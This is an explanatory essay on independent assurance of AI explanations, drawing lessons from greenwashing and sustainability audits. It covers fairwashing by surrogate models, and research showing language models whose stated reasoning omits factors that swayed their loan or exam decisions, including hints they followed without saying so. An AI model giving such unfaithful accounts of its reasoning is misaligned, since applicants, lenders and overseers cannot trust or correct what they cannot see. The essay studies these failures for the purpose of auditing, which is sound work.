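# Third-party assurance of AI explanations: what greenwashing and sustainability audits teach

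## What assurance is and what an AI explanation is

In third-party assurance of AI explanations, an independent outsider checks what a company has published about how its AI system reaches decisions, then states a conclusion that others can rely on. The practice is new and has few settled rules. Its closest model is the assurance of sustainability reports, in which companies describe their effects on the environment and society, such as carbon emissions, labour practices or damage to biodiversity. Many of these reports were misleading overall even though each sentence was true, and independent assurance was introduced to address this. Whether assurance suits AI explanations depends on what an assurer does and what an AI explanation is.

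### Greenwashing

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved money on laundry. In *Greenwash*, the economists Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define it, for an economic model of disclosure, as selectively disclosing good information about a company's environmental or social performance, without fully disclosing the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. They reject the view of some dictionaries that greenwashing is a kind of disinformation, because disinformation implies falsehood and companies are typically accused of telling the truth "but not the whole truth".

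One of their examples is Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. The company had installed the equipment on 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where the law was strictest. A checker who asked only whether the equipment existed would have passed the claim.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Assurance is an independent practitioner's stated conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a report meets set criteria. The most familiar form is the audit of a company's accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has issued a separate international standard for sustainability information, ISSA 5000, which applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

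Every assurance engagement has three parties: the company responsible for the information, the verifier who examines it, and the reader who relies on the result. According to *The five elements*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, an engagement meets the international framework only if at least one intended reader is someone other than the company. A check that a company commissions only for its own use therefore does not meet the framework.

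Besides the three parties, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) lists a subject matter, criteria, evidence and an assurance report. Under ISSA 5000, the company itself makes the claim that the verifier tests, for example by measuring its emissions and publishing a figure. The verifier judges the claim against the criteria. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), suitable criteria lead to information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A boast such as "we care for the oceans" has no suitable criteria, because no benchmark could prove it wrong. The verifier then needs enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support a written conclusion.

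The verifier gives that conclusion at one of two levels. In limited assurance, the lower level, the verifier does less work and reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error, meaning one large or important enough to change a reader's decision. In reasonable assurance, the higher level, the verifier gives a positive opinion that the report is right in all material respects.

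In the edition of the standard that Malaysia adopted, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), misstatements include omitted information and information that obscures other information. In principle, a verifier should therefore catch the selective disclosure that Lyon and Maxwell describe as greenwashing. But an engagement may cover only part of a company's report, such as the climate figures. Where the law leaves the choice to the company, it can also be selective about what it submits for assurance.

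### A lender's system and five ways to explain it

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to judge 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in each of two groups. The system approves 250 people in the first group (50%) and 185 in the second (37%). The approval gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates, is 13 percentage points. The ratio of the second group's rate to the first's is 0.74.

A gap of this size does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debts. US regulators have also recently given such gaps less legal weight. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed provisions from its credit regulation, effective 21 July 2026, that supported liability for practices that hit one group harder, whatever the lender's intentions. The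 gap still matters to people who read the developer's explanation to decide whether to buy the system, apply for a loan or open an investigation. The developer is the company that builds or supplies the system, and an explanation is the developer's account of how the system reaches decisions, in general or in one case.

The lender's developer has published a surrogate model, which is a simple model used to explain a complex one. This one is a short list of rules, checked in order until one fits. A recent default means refusal, then an income above some threshold means approval, and so on, with a fallback answer if no rule fits. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the real system. This list agrees with the system on 910 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 91%. Yet the list's approval gap is only about 6 points. Both figures can be correct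 because the system's gap amounts to only 65 approvals, and the list disagrees with the system on 90 applicants.

The numbers are based on a real experiment. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained a complex model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 0.13 between men and women. They then searched for rule lists that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best had a fidelity of 0.908 and a gap of 0.058.

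Instead of rules, a developer may publish scores for how much each input mattered. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its members. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the formula. In an invented example, a system uses only income and debt, and its average score is 0.45. For one applicant, knowing the income alone raises the expected score to 0.65, knowing the debt alone lowers it to 0.35, and knowing both gives 0.50. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes after debt, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.175. Debt's value, calculated the same way, is −0.125. The two values sum to 0.05, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. LIME, another method, fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour on cases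 similar to the applicant's. Neither method shows whether an input stands in for something else, as a postcode can for race.

A refused applicant gets a much shorter explanation. US lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Lenders otherwise have fairly wide discretion. They may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. They may select the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) gave separate guidance for lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately, but the CFPB withdrew it in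 May 2025.

Developers of large AI models also publish system cards, which describe what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. The cards cover a system in general and seldom help with a single decision. Some are frank about gaps in testing. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's stated reasoning was its real reasoning, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

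Finally, a language model can give its own reasons. If the lender's system were such a model, it might write out its reasoning before each decision, called a chain of thought, or justify the decision afterwards. Part of the trouble with such explanations is that they read well and take almost no effort to produce.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the decision, and plausible if it sounds right. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and this can go unnoticed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the risk as especially serious for language models, whose fluent explanations may hide a reliance on spurious patterns.

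In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) produced two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, differing in one respect, and compared a model's decisions on them. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed some decisions, and applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses in the reversed cases. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to object to it.

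Researchers disagree about how much such self-explanations are worth. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues are more hopeful. They showed one model another model's answer to a question and had it predict that other model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, the explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. They also helped more than explanations by other, stronger models, which suggests that a model has some knowledge of itself that outsiders lack.

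In the same experiments, however, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. The average may encourage an engineer, but it is little comfort to a refused applicant, who cannot tell whether their own explanation is one of the misleading ones. A verifier who vouched for all the explanations because of the average would be vouching for the misleading ones too.

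### How far the comparison with greenwashing holds

Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, in *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, were among the first to compare the technology industry's conduct with greenwashing. Writing in the year Google published its seven AI principles, they used "machinewashing" to describe the industry's ethics campaigns, which they likened to advertisements in which polluters had presented themselves as environmentally friendly. They criticized statements of principle, a corporate book and an ethics panel, all of them hard to prove false. Later researchers in business ethics extended the comparison to omission and selective disclosure. They also warned that an algorithm is harder for outsiders to inspect than a factory and that a software update can change it overnight.

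An explanation of a particular AI system is better suited to assurance than a statement of principle, because its claims are about something a verifier can run. Most parts of an assurance engagement have an obvious counterpart in the assurance of an AI explanation.

| Part | Sustainability report | The lender's rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The business that reports its emissions | The developer |
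| Verifier | An independent assurance firm | An independent auditor with access to the system |
| Reader | Investors, customers, regulators | Applicants, buyers of the system, regulators |
| Claim | "Our emissions fell by a tenth" | "These rules show how the system decides" |
| Criteria | A published reporting standard | No settled equivalent |
| Evidence | Fuel bills, meter readings | Past decisions, tests on altered applications |
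| Report | A written conclusion | A written conclusion |

The gap in the criteria row reflects a real difference between the two subjects. A factory emits some amount of carbon dioxide whether or not anyone reports it, so even a rough estimate refers to a real quantity. ISSA 5000 can therefore define a misstatement as the difference between the disclosure and the appropriate measurement. An explanation, however, is a simplification. A rule list that agreed with the system in every case might be as long and obscure as the system itself, so a useful one has to leave things out. The verifier must judge which omissions would change a reader's mind, rather than treat every omission as an error.

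There is no agreed measure of faithfulness to help with that judgment. Researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary by task and model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this an "open validation problem". Popoola and Sheppard go further, arguing that explanation methods applied after the fact are structurally incapable of certifying that a system reasons in the same way about different groups.

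These objections are stronger against some claims than others. The approval gap and the rule list's fidelity are both counts, so a verifier can establish them from the decision records. It is harder to verify that the system refused someone because of their debts, since the records alone do not show what it would have done if the debts had been smaller.

### Laws that come close

None of the best-known regimes requires an independent verifier to assure an AI explanation as such, though a newer or narrower rule may. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out such audits, describe in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) how they test a tool's results for disparate impact. These tests do not cover the developer's account of the tool's reasoning. The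 EU's AI Act uses conformity assessments to check systems against its requirements. US credit law requires accurate reasons for a refusal, but the CFPB's commentary on that duty does not require an outside check.

The EU's Digital Services Act probably comes closest. Online platforms must set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the act, including this duty, so an auditor has to form a view on a published description of how an algorithm works. Neither that act nor New York's law covers a lender's rule list.

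## How voluntary sustainability reports misled their readers

A researcher needs a second record of the same facts to show that a true report misled its readers, preferably one that the company could not word in its own favor. Such records are scarce, but one of the clearest cases comes from American electric utilities, which reported their greenhouse gas reductions to one federal agency and their fuel use to another.

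### The US greenhouse gas registry

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 directed the US Department of Energy to set up a registry in which companies could record cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Participation was voluntary, and the department wanted many companies to join. Its first rules, from 1994, were "intentionally flexible", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), which replaced them. A company could choose which gases to report, and whether to report its total emissions, its reductions or just a single project. It could also choose as its starting point any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level of emissions, as the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) explains.

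Suppose a utility replaces an old coal unit with a gas one and saves 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Demand is growing, so its other coal plants run for longer and emit 3 million tonnes more. The utility reports only the project, so the registry accurately shows a reduction of 1 million tonnes even though the company's total emissions have risen by 2 million.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, found that between 1995 and 2003 the participating utilities, taken together, reported reductions while their emissions rose. Utilities that stayed out of the programme cut their emissions. An early version of the study examined 550 reports and found that emissions had actually risen in 323 cases, or 59%.

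The evidence came from the records of fuel burned that utilities must file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company officer signs the form, an independent accountant certifies it, and both the officer and the company risk significant penalties. The registry had none of these safeguards. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) calculates emissions from the carbon content of each fuel. Coal contains 25.97 million tonnes of carbon per quadrillion British thermal units, and natural gas 14.47 million. Multiplying by 3.7, the approximate weight of carbon dioxide relative to the carbon in it, gives about 96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for coal and 54 million for gas. Utilities had no viable way of capturing carbon at the time, so the carbon in the fuel was released into the air. Chimney readings were less dependable, since an environmental group had reported that turbulence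 could inflate them by 10% to 30%.

Lyon thought the utilities had taken advantage of "lax and inconsistent reporting rules", but he did not accuse them of lying. They had an incentive to do so because the registry offered publicity and better relations with regulators, and consultants advised that voluntary efforts might delay regulation. If regulation came anyway, a recorded reduction might earn the company credit.

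It is less clear how much of the problem came from single-project reporting. Lyon and Maxwell cite it as exactly what they mean by greenwash. But Kim and Lyon found no significant difference in how far utilities misstated their progress between those that reported on projects and those that reported on the whole company. Companies that reported on the whole business could still pick a convenient baseline, or report emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. Requiring company-wide reporting alone might therefore have achieved little.

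The 2006 rules did not fully close the gap. They required company-wide data only from companies that wanted to "register" their reductions, which brought more recognition. Others could still report without registering. The department encouraged independent verification and let verified companies file less detailed reports, but did not require it. It also declined to make participation compulsory, saying Congress had given it no power to do so. The programme lost its funding and shut down in 2011, though officially it was only suspended.

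### Selective disclosure around the world

The registry study covered one industry in one country. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) looked for selective disclosure among 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data for 2004 to 2007. They bought the data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage and sells the results to investors, governments and the companies themselves.

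For each company they compared two shares. One was the share of its relevant environmental indicators, such as arsenic released or water consumed, for which it had published a worldwide figure. The other was the share of its environmental damage, valued in dollars, that those published indicators covered. The selective disclosure score is the difference:

*score = share of indicators disclosed − share of damage disclosed*

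A railway company with 27 relevant pollutants that publishes figures for 22 of them has disclosed 81% of its indicators and looks very open. If those 22 cause only 51% of its damage, its score is 0.30, and the five it left out cause almost half the damage. In principle, scores range from −1, for a company that discloses only its worst impacts, to 1, for one that discloses everything except its worst impacts.

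In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that more environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively than cleaner ones, although they might be expected to have more to hide. The difference was largest in countries with many environmental organisations or strong civil liberties. The researchers attribute this to scrutiny from regulators and campaigners, who already watch heavy polluters and so make it harder for them to get away with selective reporting.

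The average score was −0.10, so the average company disclosed a somewhat larger share of its damage than of its indicators. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the score measures only how misleading the selection is, not how much the reader learns. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score, because those emissions are most of the damage in its industry. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything.

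### Companies that understated their progress

Some companies instead understate their progress, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwashing" in their 2014 paper. They went back to 54 utilities in the registry and calculated a gap for each year, defined as the reported reduction minus the actual one, divided by the reported one. A utility that reports a cut of 100,000 tonnes has a gap of 20% if it achieves 80,000 and −20% if it achieves 120,000. Many utilities had exaggerated their reductions and many others had understated them, but many more had gaps close to zero, and the median gap was 5.5%.

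A company may hide its emissions cuts because its shareholders would not welcome them. Cutting emissions costs money, and Kim and Lyon cite earlier studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary cuts. Their own results fit this explanation. Utilities were more likely to understate their progress in states that had deregulated electricity, where regulators no longer guaranteed a fair return on investment, especially if their profits were low. Growing utilities, which needed permits for new plants and the goodwill of regulators, tended to exaggerate their progress.

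Outside attention again made a difference. The paper estimates that growth affected exaggeration only about a third as much in a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, as it would have in a state with no members. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, Lyon sums up the pattern by saying that companies communicate "based on who's watching them most closely". Whether a report is more likely to overstate or understate a company's performance therefore depends on whom the company wrote it for, and a verifier who looks only for boasts will miss some errors.

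### Wording that obscures pollution

Recent research has studied language instead of figures. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) examines 228,912 transcripts of conference calls, in which companies brief investors by telephone, from 2002 to 2019. All the companies were American and monitored by the Environmental Protection Agency. The paper measures deception by counting vague and evasive language within a 20-word window around each environmental term. It then compares this count with the toxic releases that the companies reported to the agency, relative to their sales.

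Companies that polluted more used more evasive language, mainly in calls during the year of the pollution and the first half of the next, when outsiders still knew little about that year's releases. The evasive companies had higher share returns, more money from green funds and better environmental ratings than less evasive companies with similar pollution, and some of these advantages faded as better information came out. The agency also added chemicals to its reporting list between 2011 and 2019, and companies that had to report them were more evasive too, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Even so, counting words cannot establish that a particular speaker was dodging a question, since an executive who does not know the answer will also sound vague.

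Vague wording seems to help companies even when their readers are professionals. Fordham University's *Faculty Research with Eun-Hee Kim* describes a study of companies that reported bad news to the CDP, an organisation that rates environmental disclosures. Companies that used more ambiguous language had smaller falls in their ratings, because the CDP hesitated to penalise what it could not clearly interpret. A verifier who gives unclear statements the benefit of the doubt would create the same incentive to be vague.

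### How common greenwashing is

The highest estimates come from TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm that surveyed products in large North American shops. Lyon and Maxwell report that in its 2007 survey, all but one of 1,018 products carried claims that were false or risked misleading consumers. In 2009 the figure was 98% of 2,219 products. TerraChoice had a commercial interest in the subject, and its test was very hard to pass, because a claim could fail for being unproven, vague or irrelevant as well as false. The most common fault in 2007, found on 57% of the products, was a "hidden tradeoff", such as advertising the recycled content of paper without mentioning the energy and water used to make it. Few labels have room for a full environmental account, so a strict reader could find this fault on almost any of them.

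More careful measures have the same weakness. Suppose a company causes $700,000 of damage through arsenic and $300,000 through greenhouse gases, and publishes only the greenhouse gas figure. It has disclosed half its indicators and 30% of its damage, so its score on the Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measure is 0.20. This uses Trucost's value of $31 per ton of greenhouse gas. At $93 a ton, the greenhouse gas damage would be $900,000, the disclosed share would rise to 56%, and the score would drop to −0.06. The same report would then count as slightly better than neutral instead of selective. Trucost also estimated total damage largely from a company's revenue in each industry, so its estimate for a company with unusually clean plants could be as high as for its competitors.

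Even analyses of the registry are hard to reconcile. A utility that reports a cut while its emissions rise has a gap of more than 100%. The early count found this in 59% of reports, which implies a median gap above 100%, but the later paper puts the median at 5.5%. The different samples, 550 reports and 396 annual observations, may partly explain the discrepancy.

*Strategic Environmental Deception* acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition of greenwashing. *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that regulation has been debated without basic facts about what companies' disclosures contain. These are good reasons to distrust any single percentage for how much greenwashing there is. They matter most to legislators, who have to decide whether the problem is large enough to justify the cost of compulsory assurance, and less to a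 verifier, who can compare one report with one company's records. A verifier could see what was wrong with Royal Caribbean's claim about its wastewater treatment, for example, without a definition of greenwashing.

### Four kinds of misleading disclosure

The failures fall into four kinds, which can also occur in a developer's explanation of an AI system.

| Kind | What the company does | Example | What can expose it |
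|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the favourable part | Reports good results and leaves out bad ones | A railway that discloses 22 pollutants and omits the 5 worst | A complete list of what it could have reported |
| Choosing the boundary | Decides which operations, years or comparisons count, so that the harm falls outside | A utility that measures its progress from a convenient year | The same calculation with a different boundary |
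| Vague wording | Says something too unclear to be proved wrong | Evasive answers on an investor call | A request for a definition and a figure |
| Plain falsehood | States something untrue | An invented emissions figure | A comparison with the original records |

A company can also change its reporting boundary by selling assets. *Strategic Environmental Deception* cites 2025 research by Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies could gain financially from selling polluting plants without any real reduction in pollution. The seller can truthfully report lower emissions while the plant keeps operating under a new owner.

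People who call for reports to be checked usually have plain falsehoods in mind. Companies do sometimes lie outright. Volkswagen, for instance, programmed diesel cars to run cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. But *Strategic Environmental Deception* describes explicit falsehoods as relatively rare, because of the legal risk, and typically detectable through an independent audit or outside data. Companies can mislead readers in other ways that carry less risk.

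Checking each sentence for truth works well against false statements. It can also catch vague wording if the checker refuses to pass sentences with no definite meaning. It fails against a favourable selection of facts because the checker starts from the published claims and looks for the records behind them. For the utility that replaced a coal unit, the checker would find the saving of 1 million tonnes in the project's records and approve the claim. The checker would miss the coal plants that ran for longer because no sentence in the report mentions them. To find them, the checker has to start from all the fuel the company bought and check whether the report accounts for it.

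A conveniently chosen boundary, such as a baseline year, is hard to catch because a verifier who recalculates the figure may get the same answer. If a utility emitted 10 million tonnes in 1987, 8 million in 1990 and 9 million today, its emissions have fallen by 10% since 1987 but risen by 12.5% since 1990. Both figures are correct, and nothing in the records shows which year the company should have used. The verifier needs a rule that fixes the baseline in advance, or else has to check whether the claim holds for several baselines. Either way, the verifier needs many more records than the company would hand over to support its own figure.

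## How an AI explanation can hide bias

Each of the four kinds of misleading disclosure in sustainability reports has a counterpart in AI explanations, so a verifier can use the four kinds as a checklist.

| Kind | What the developer does | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the favourable part | Publishes the kindest of several explanations that fit about equally well, or stays silent about an input that stands in for race or sex | No stated reason for the choice of method; no mention of what postcode or similar inputs may reveal |
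| Choosing the boundary | Explains the cases, groups or comparisons that make the system look fair | Overall averages with no figures for each group; hand-picked examples |
| Vague wording | Supplies fluent or detailed text that does not identify what drove the decision | Reasons that would suit almost any decision; much about the data and little about how the system uses it |
| Plain falsehood | Names a reason that played no part | Reasons that contradict the person's own records |

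### One explanation among many

Many different rule lists could match the lender's system on about 910 of its 1,000 applicants, but their approval gaps would differ. A developer could publish the list with the smallest gap and report its fidelity accurately. This is one form of fairwashing, or presenting an unfair system as fair.

Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 how much the choice of explanation can understate a system's bias. In the census experiment, the best rule list showed less than half the real gap. They also used records of offenders in Florida and a system that predicted who would reoffend within two years. The best rule list for that system matched 74.8% of its predictions and showed a gap between racial groups of 0.080, while the system's real gap was 0.17.

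The Florida list is the less convincing of the two because its predictions differ from the system's for one person in four. It was easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair. For each of 2,634 women who received the unfavourable prediction in the census experiment, the researchers found an explanation that matched the prediction and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

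They also ran a tool that ranks inputs by importance, and it placed gender second for the census system and last for the rule list. A verifier who used such a tool on the published explanation instead of the system would have found nothing wrong.

Even honest developers have to choose which explanation to present, because standard methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

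The paper proposes several measures of disagreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

*feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k*

Suppose one method ranks debt, income and length of residence as the main reasons for a refusal, and another ranks income, debt and postcode. The two lists share two of their three inputs, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, counts only inputs that hold the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

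Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data, which had 20 features instead of 7. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

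Recent studies of financial systems have also found that explanation methods can disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs for a credit-risk system, but LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) applied two versions of SHAP to the same fraud-detection model and found a correlation of only 0.49 between their rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

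The choice of explanation method can affect what a reader learns about bias. *XALIGN* (2026) compares three methods on a credit system that uses age. Under all three, being in the youngest group pushed the result in one direction. Under two of them, being in several of the older groups pushed it the other way, but under the third, that effect was close to zero. A developer who wanted to play down the role of age could publish only the third method's result, without changing any numbers.

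A developer can also choose the type of explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a bank could explain one refused loan by naming the input that mattered most in an approximation of the model, describing a change that would have reversed the decision, or having a loan officer write a sentence afterwards. It warns that an explanation offered as proof of fairness may be "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

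### Inputs that stand in for race or sex

A developer may truthfully say that its system never receives an applicant's race, but if racial groups live in different districts, the postcode can carry much of the same information. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites 2020 research by Raghavan and colleagues showing that commercial hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude characteristics such as race and sex.

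The reverse can also happen, when a system uses race but its explanation mentions only postcodes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity while using entirely different inputs from the system. Suppose everyone in the lender's first group lives north of a river and everyone in the second lives south of it. If the system approves the first group and refuses the second, the rule "approve applicants from the north" matches every decision, even though the system never uses addresses.

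Real neighbourhoods are rarely so divided, but the match can still be very close. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a system for bail decisions that used race and gender. Explanations of it that mentioned neither had over 97% fidelity. High fidelity is therefore poor evidence that an explanation identifies the right inputs.

Some stand-ins for protected traits are less obvious than a postcode. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, three of the seven language models approved applicants 2 to 5 percentage points more often when the applicants seemed proficient in English, and seldom gave this as a reason. Proficiency can stand in for national origin, but it might also be a legitimate consideration in some decisions. The researchers leave that judgment to whoever uses their test.

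Equal approval rates do not rule out bias either. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group and are both approved. The system counts debt more heavily against one of them and income more heavily in favour of the other. A verifier who compared only the outcomes would see no difference.

### Which people the explanation covers

An overall fidelity figure can hide a poor fit for one group. Suppose the lender's rule list disagrees with the system on 26 applicants in the first group and 64 in the second. Its fidelity is then 91% overall, but 94.8% for the first group and 87.2% for the second.

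The direction of the errors also matters, because they make the gap between the two groups look like 5.8 points instead of 13. In the second group, the list approves 42 people whom the system refused and refuses 22 whom it approved, so it shows 205 approvals instead of the actual 185. In the first group, it approves 5 people whom the system refused and refuses 21 whom it approved, so it shows 234 approvals instead of 250.

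An AI explanation can fit some groups better than others, even if nobody intends it. Popoola and Sheppard cite research from 2020 that found explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities.

An explanation may also fit the people who asked for it better than it fits others. Aïvodji and colleagues measured their results on a hypothetical group of people who complain of unfair treatment. Fidelity tended to be slightly lower when they tried the explanations on other people. A verifier should therefore ask whose cases the developer used to calculate the published figure.

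A developer who explains a prediction with similar cases can also choose what to show about those cases. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately discriminatory system that predicts that Black men who graduate from law school will fail the bar exam and all other graduates will pass. The explanation beside each prediction could show three similar candidates with their real exam results instead of the system's predictions for them. Only a fraction of the Black men in the data had failed, so these examples helped to hide that the system predicted failure for all of them.

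The same explanation gave the system's accuracy as 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that every candidate would pass.

### Reassuring prose

Correll and colleagues use the term "trust junk" for detail that makes an explanation more persuasive without making it more useful. Their explanation included the size of the dataset, the candidate's academic record, and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the system. These details were correct, but they implied that the system considered the academic record, when it used only race and gender.

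*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values and rules into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers. It warns that this prose may be plausible without being faithful to the underlying system. A list of SHAP values does not show how debt and income combined to cause a rejection, so a language model that explains this has to add that account itself.

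### The reasons language models give

When the language model itself makes the decision, its stated reasons may leave out what swayed it. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, as Young recounts in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some types of misleading hint, the models acknowledged its influence as little as 25% of the time.

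Young gave 12 openly available models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these, words connected with the hint appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in the answer a user would see. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. The share with such words only in the preliminary reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

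These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful with one classification method and 82.6% with another. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that a model may respond differently each time, so a single run proves little.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested more realistic decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions, without planted hints. All seven models responded to factors that they seldom or never cited. The detected gender effects favoured women and the detected race effects favoured minorities, so a verifier who tested only for harm to women and minorities would have missed them. Some models also disclosed factors more often than others. For one racial factor, GPT-4.1 mentioned race in 6% of its ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. A verifier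 who counted mentions of race would have judged Grok more biased because it disclosed race more often.

### Whether misleading explanations raise trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their bail system on 41 law students. They had first asked students which facts a bail decision should use. The top choices were race and gender for facts to leave out, and prior jail time and missed court dates for facts to include. Each participant then saw either the system's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

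| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules, which used race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The effect was very large, even though the researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. But each version had only about ten readers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers also let six other students explore several explanations of the system, and only one student trusted the system.

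In the bar exam experiment, 83 people saw the discriminatory system with different amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail. Those who saw the most detail agreed with the system's predictions 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported more trust in the system than those who saw the least. Extra detail had a weaker effect on judgments of fairness. It made people rate the system as fairer with respect to race, but did not significantly change their ratings of gender bias or overall bias. No participant fully worked out how the system made its predictions.

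A clear explanation can reduce trust in an AI system by exposing its bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with 818 non-experts, who trusted a biased system less the better they understood it, largely because they noticed the bias. Making the system fairer raised trust. Changing the display so that people noticed less bias also raised it, by a little under half as much. A developer who explains an unfair system clearly may therefore lose customers to a competitor whose explanations are less clear.

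*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations of an AI system's fairness reduced bias in people's parole decisions but did not significantly reduce their tendency to defer to the machine. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people were more willing to accept a less accurate system if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. This may be reasonable, since people have less to fear from a bad decision they can challenge, but it also means that an explanation can lead people to accept a poor system.

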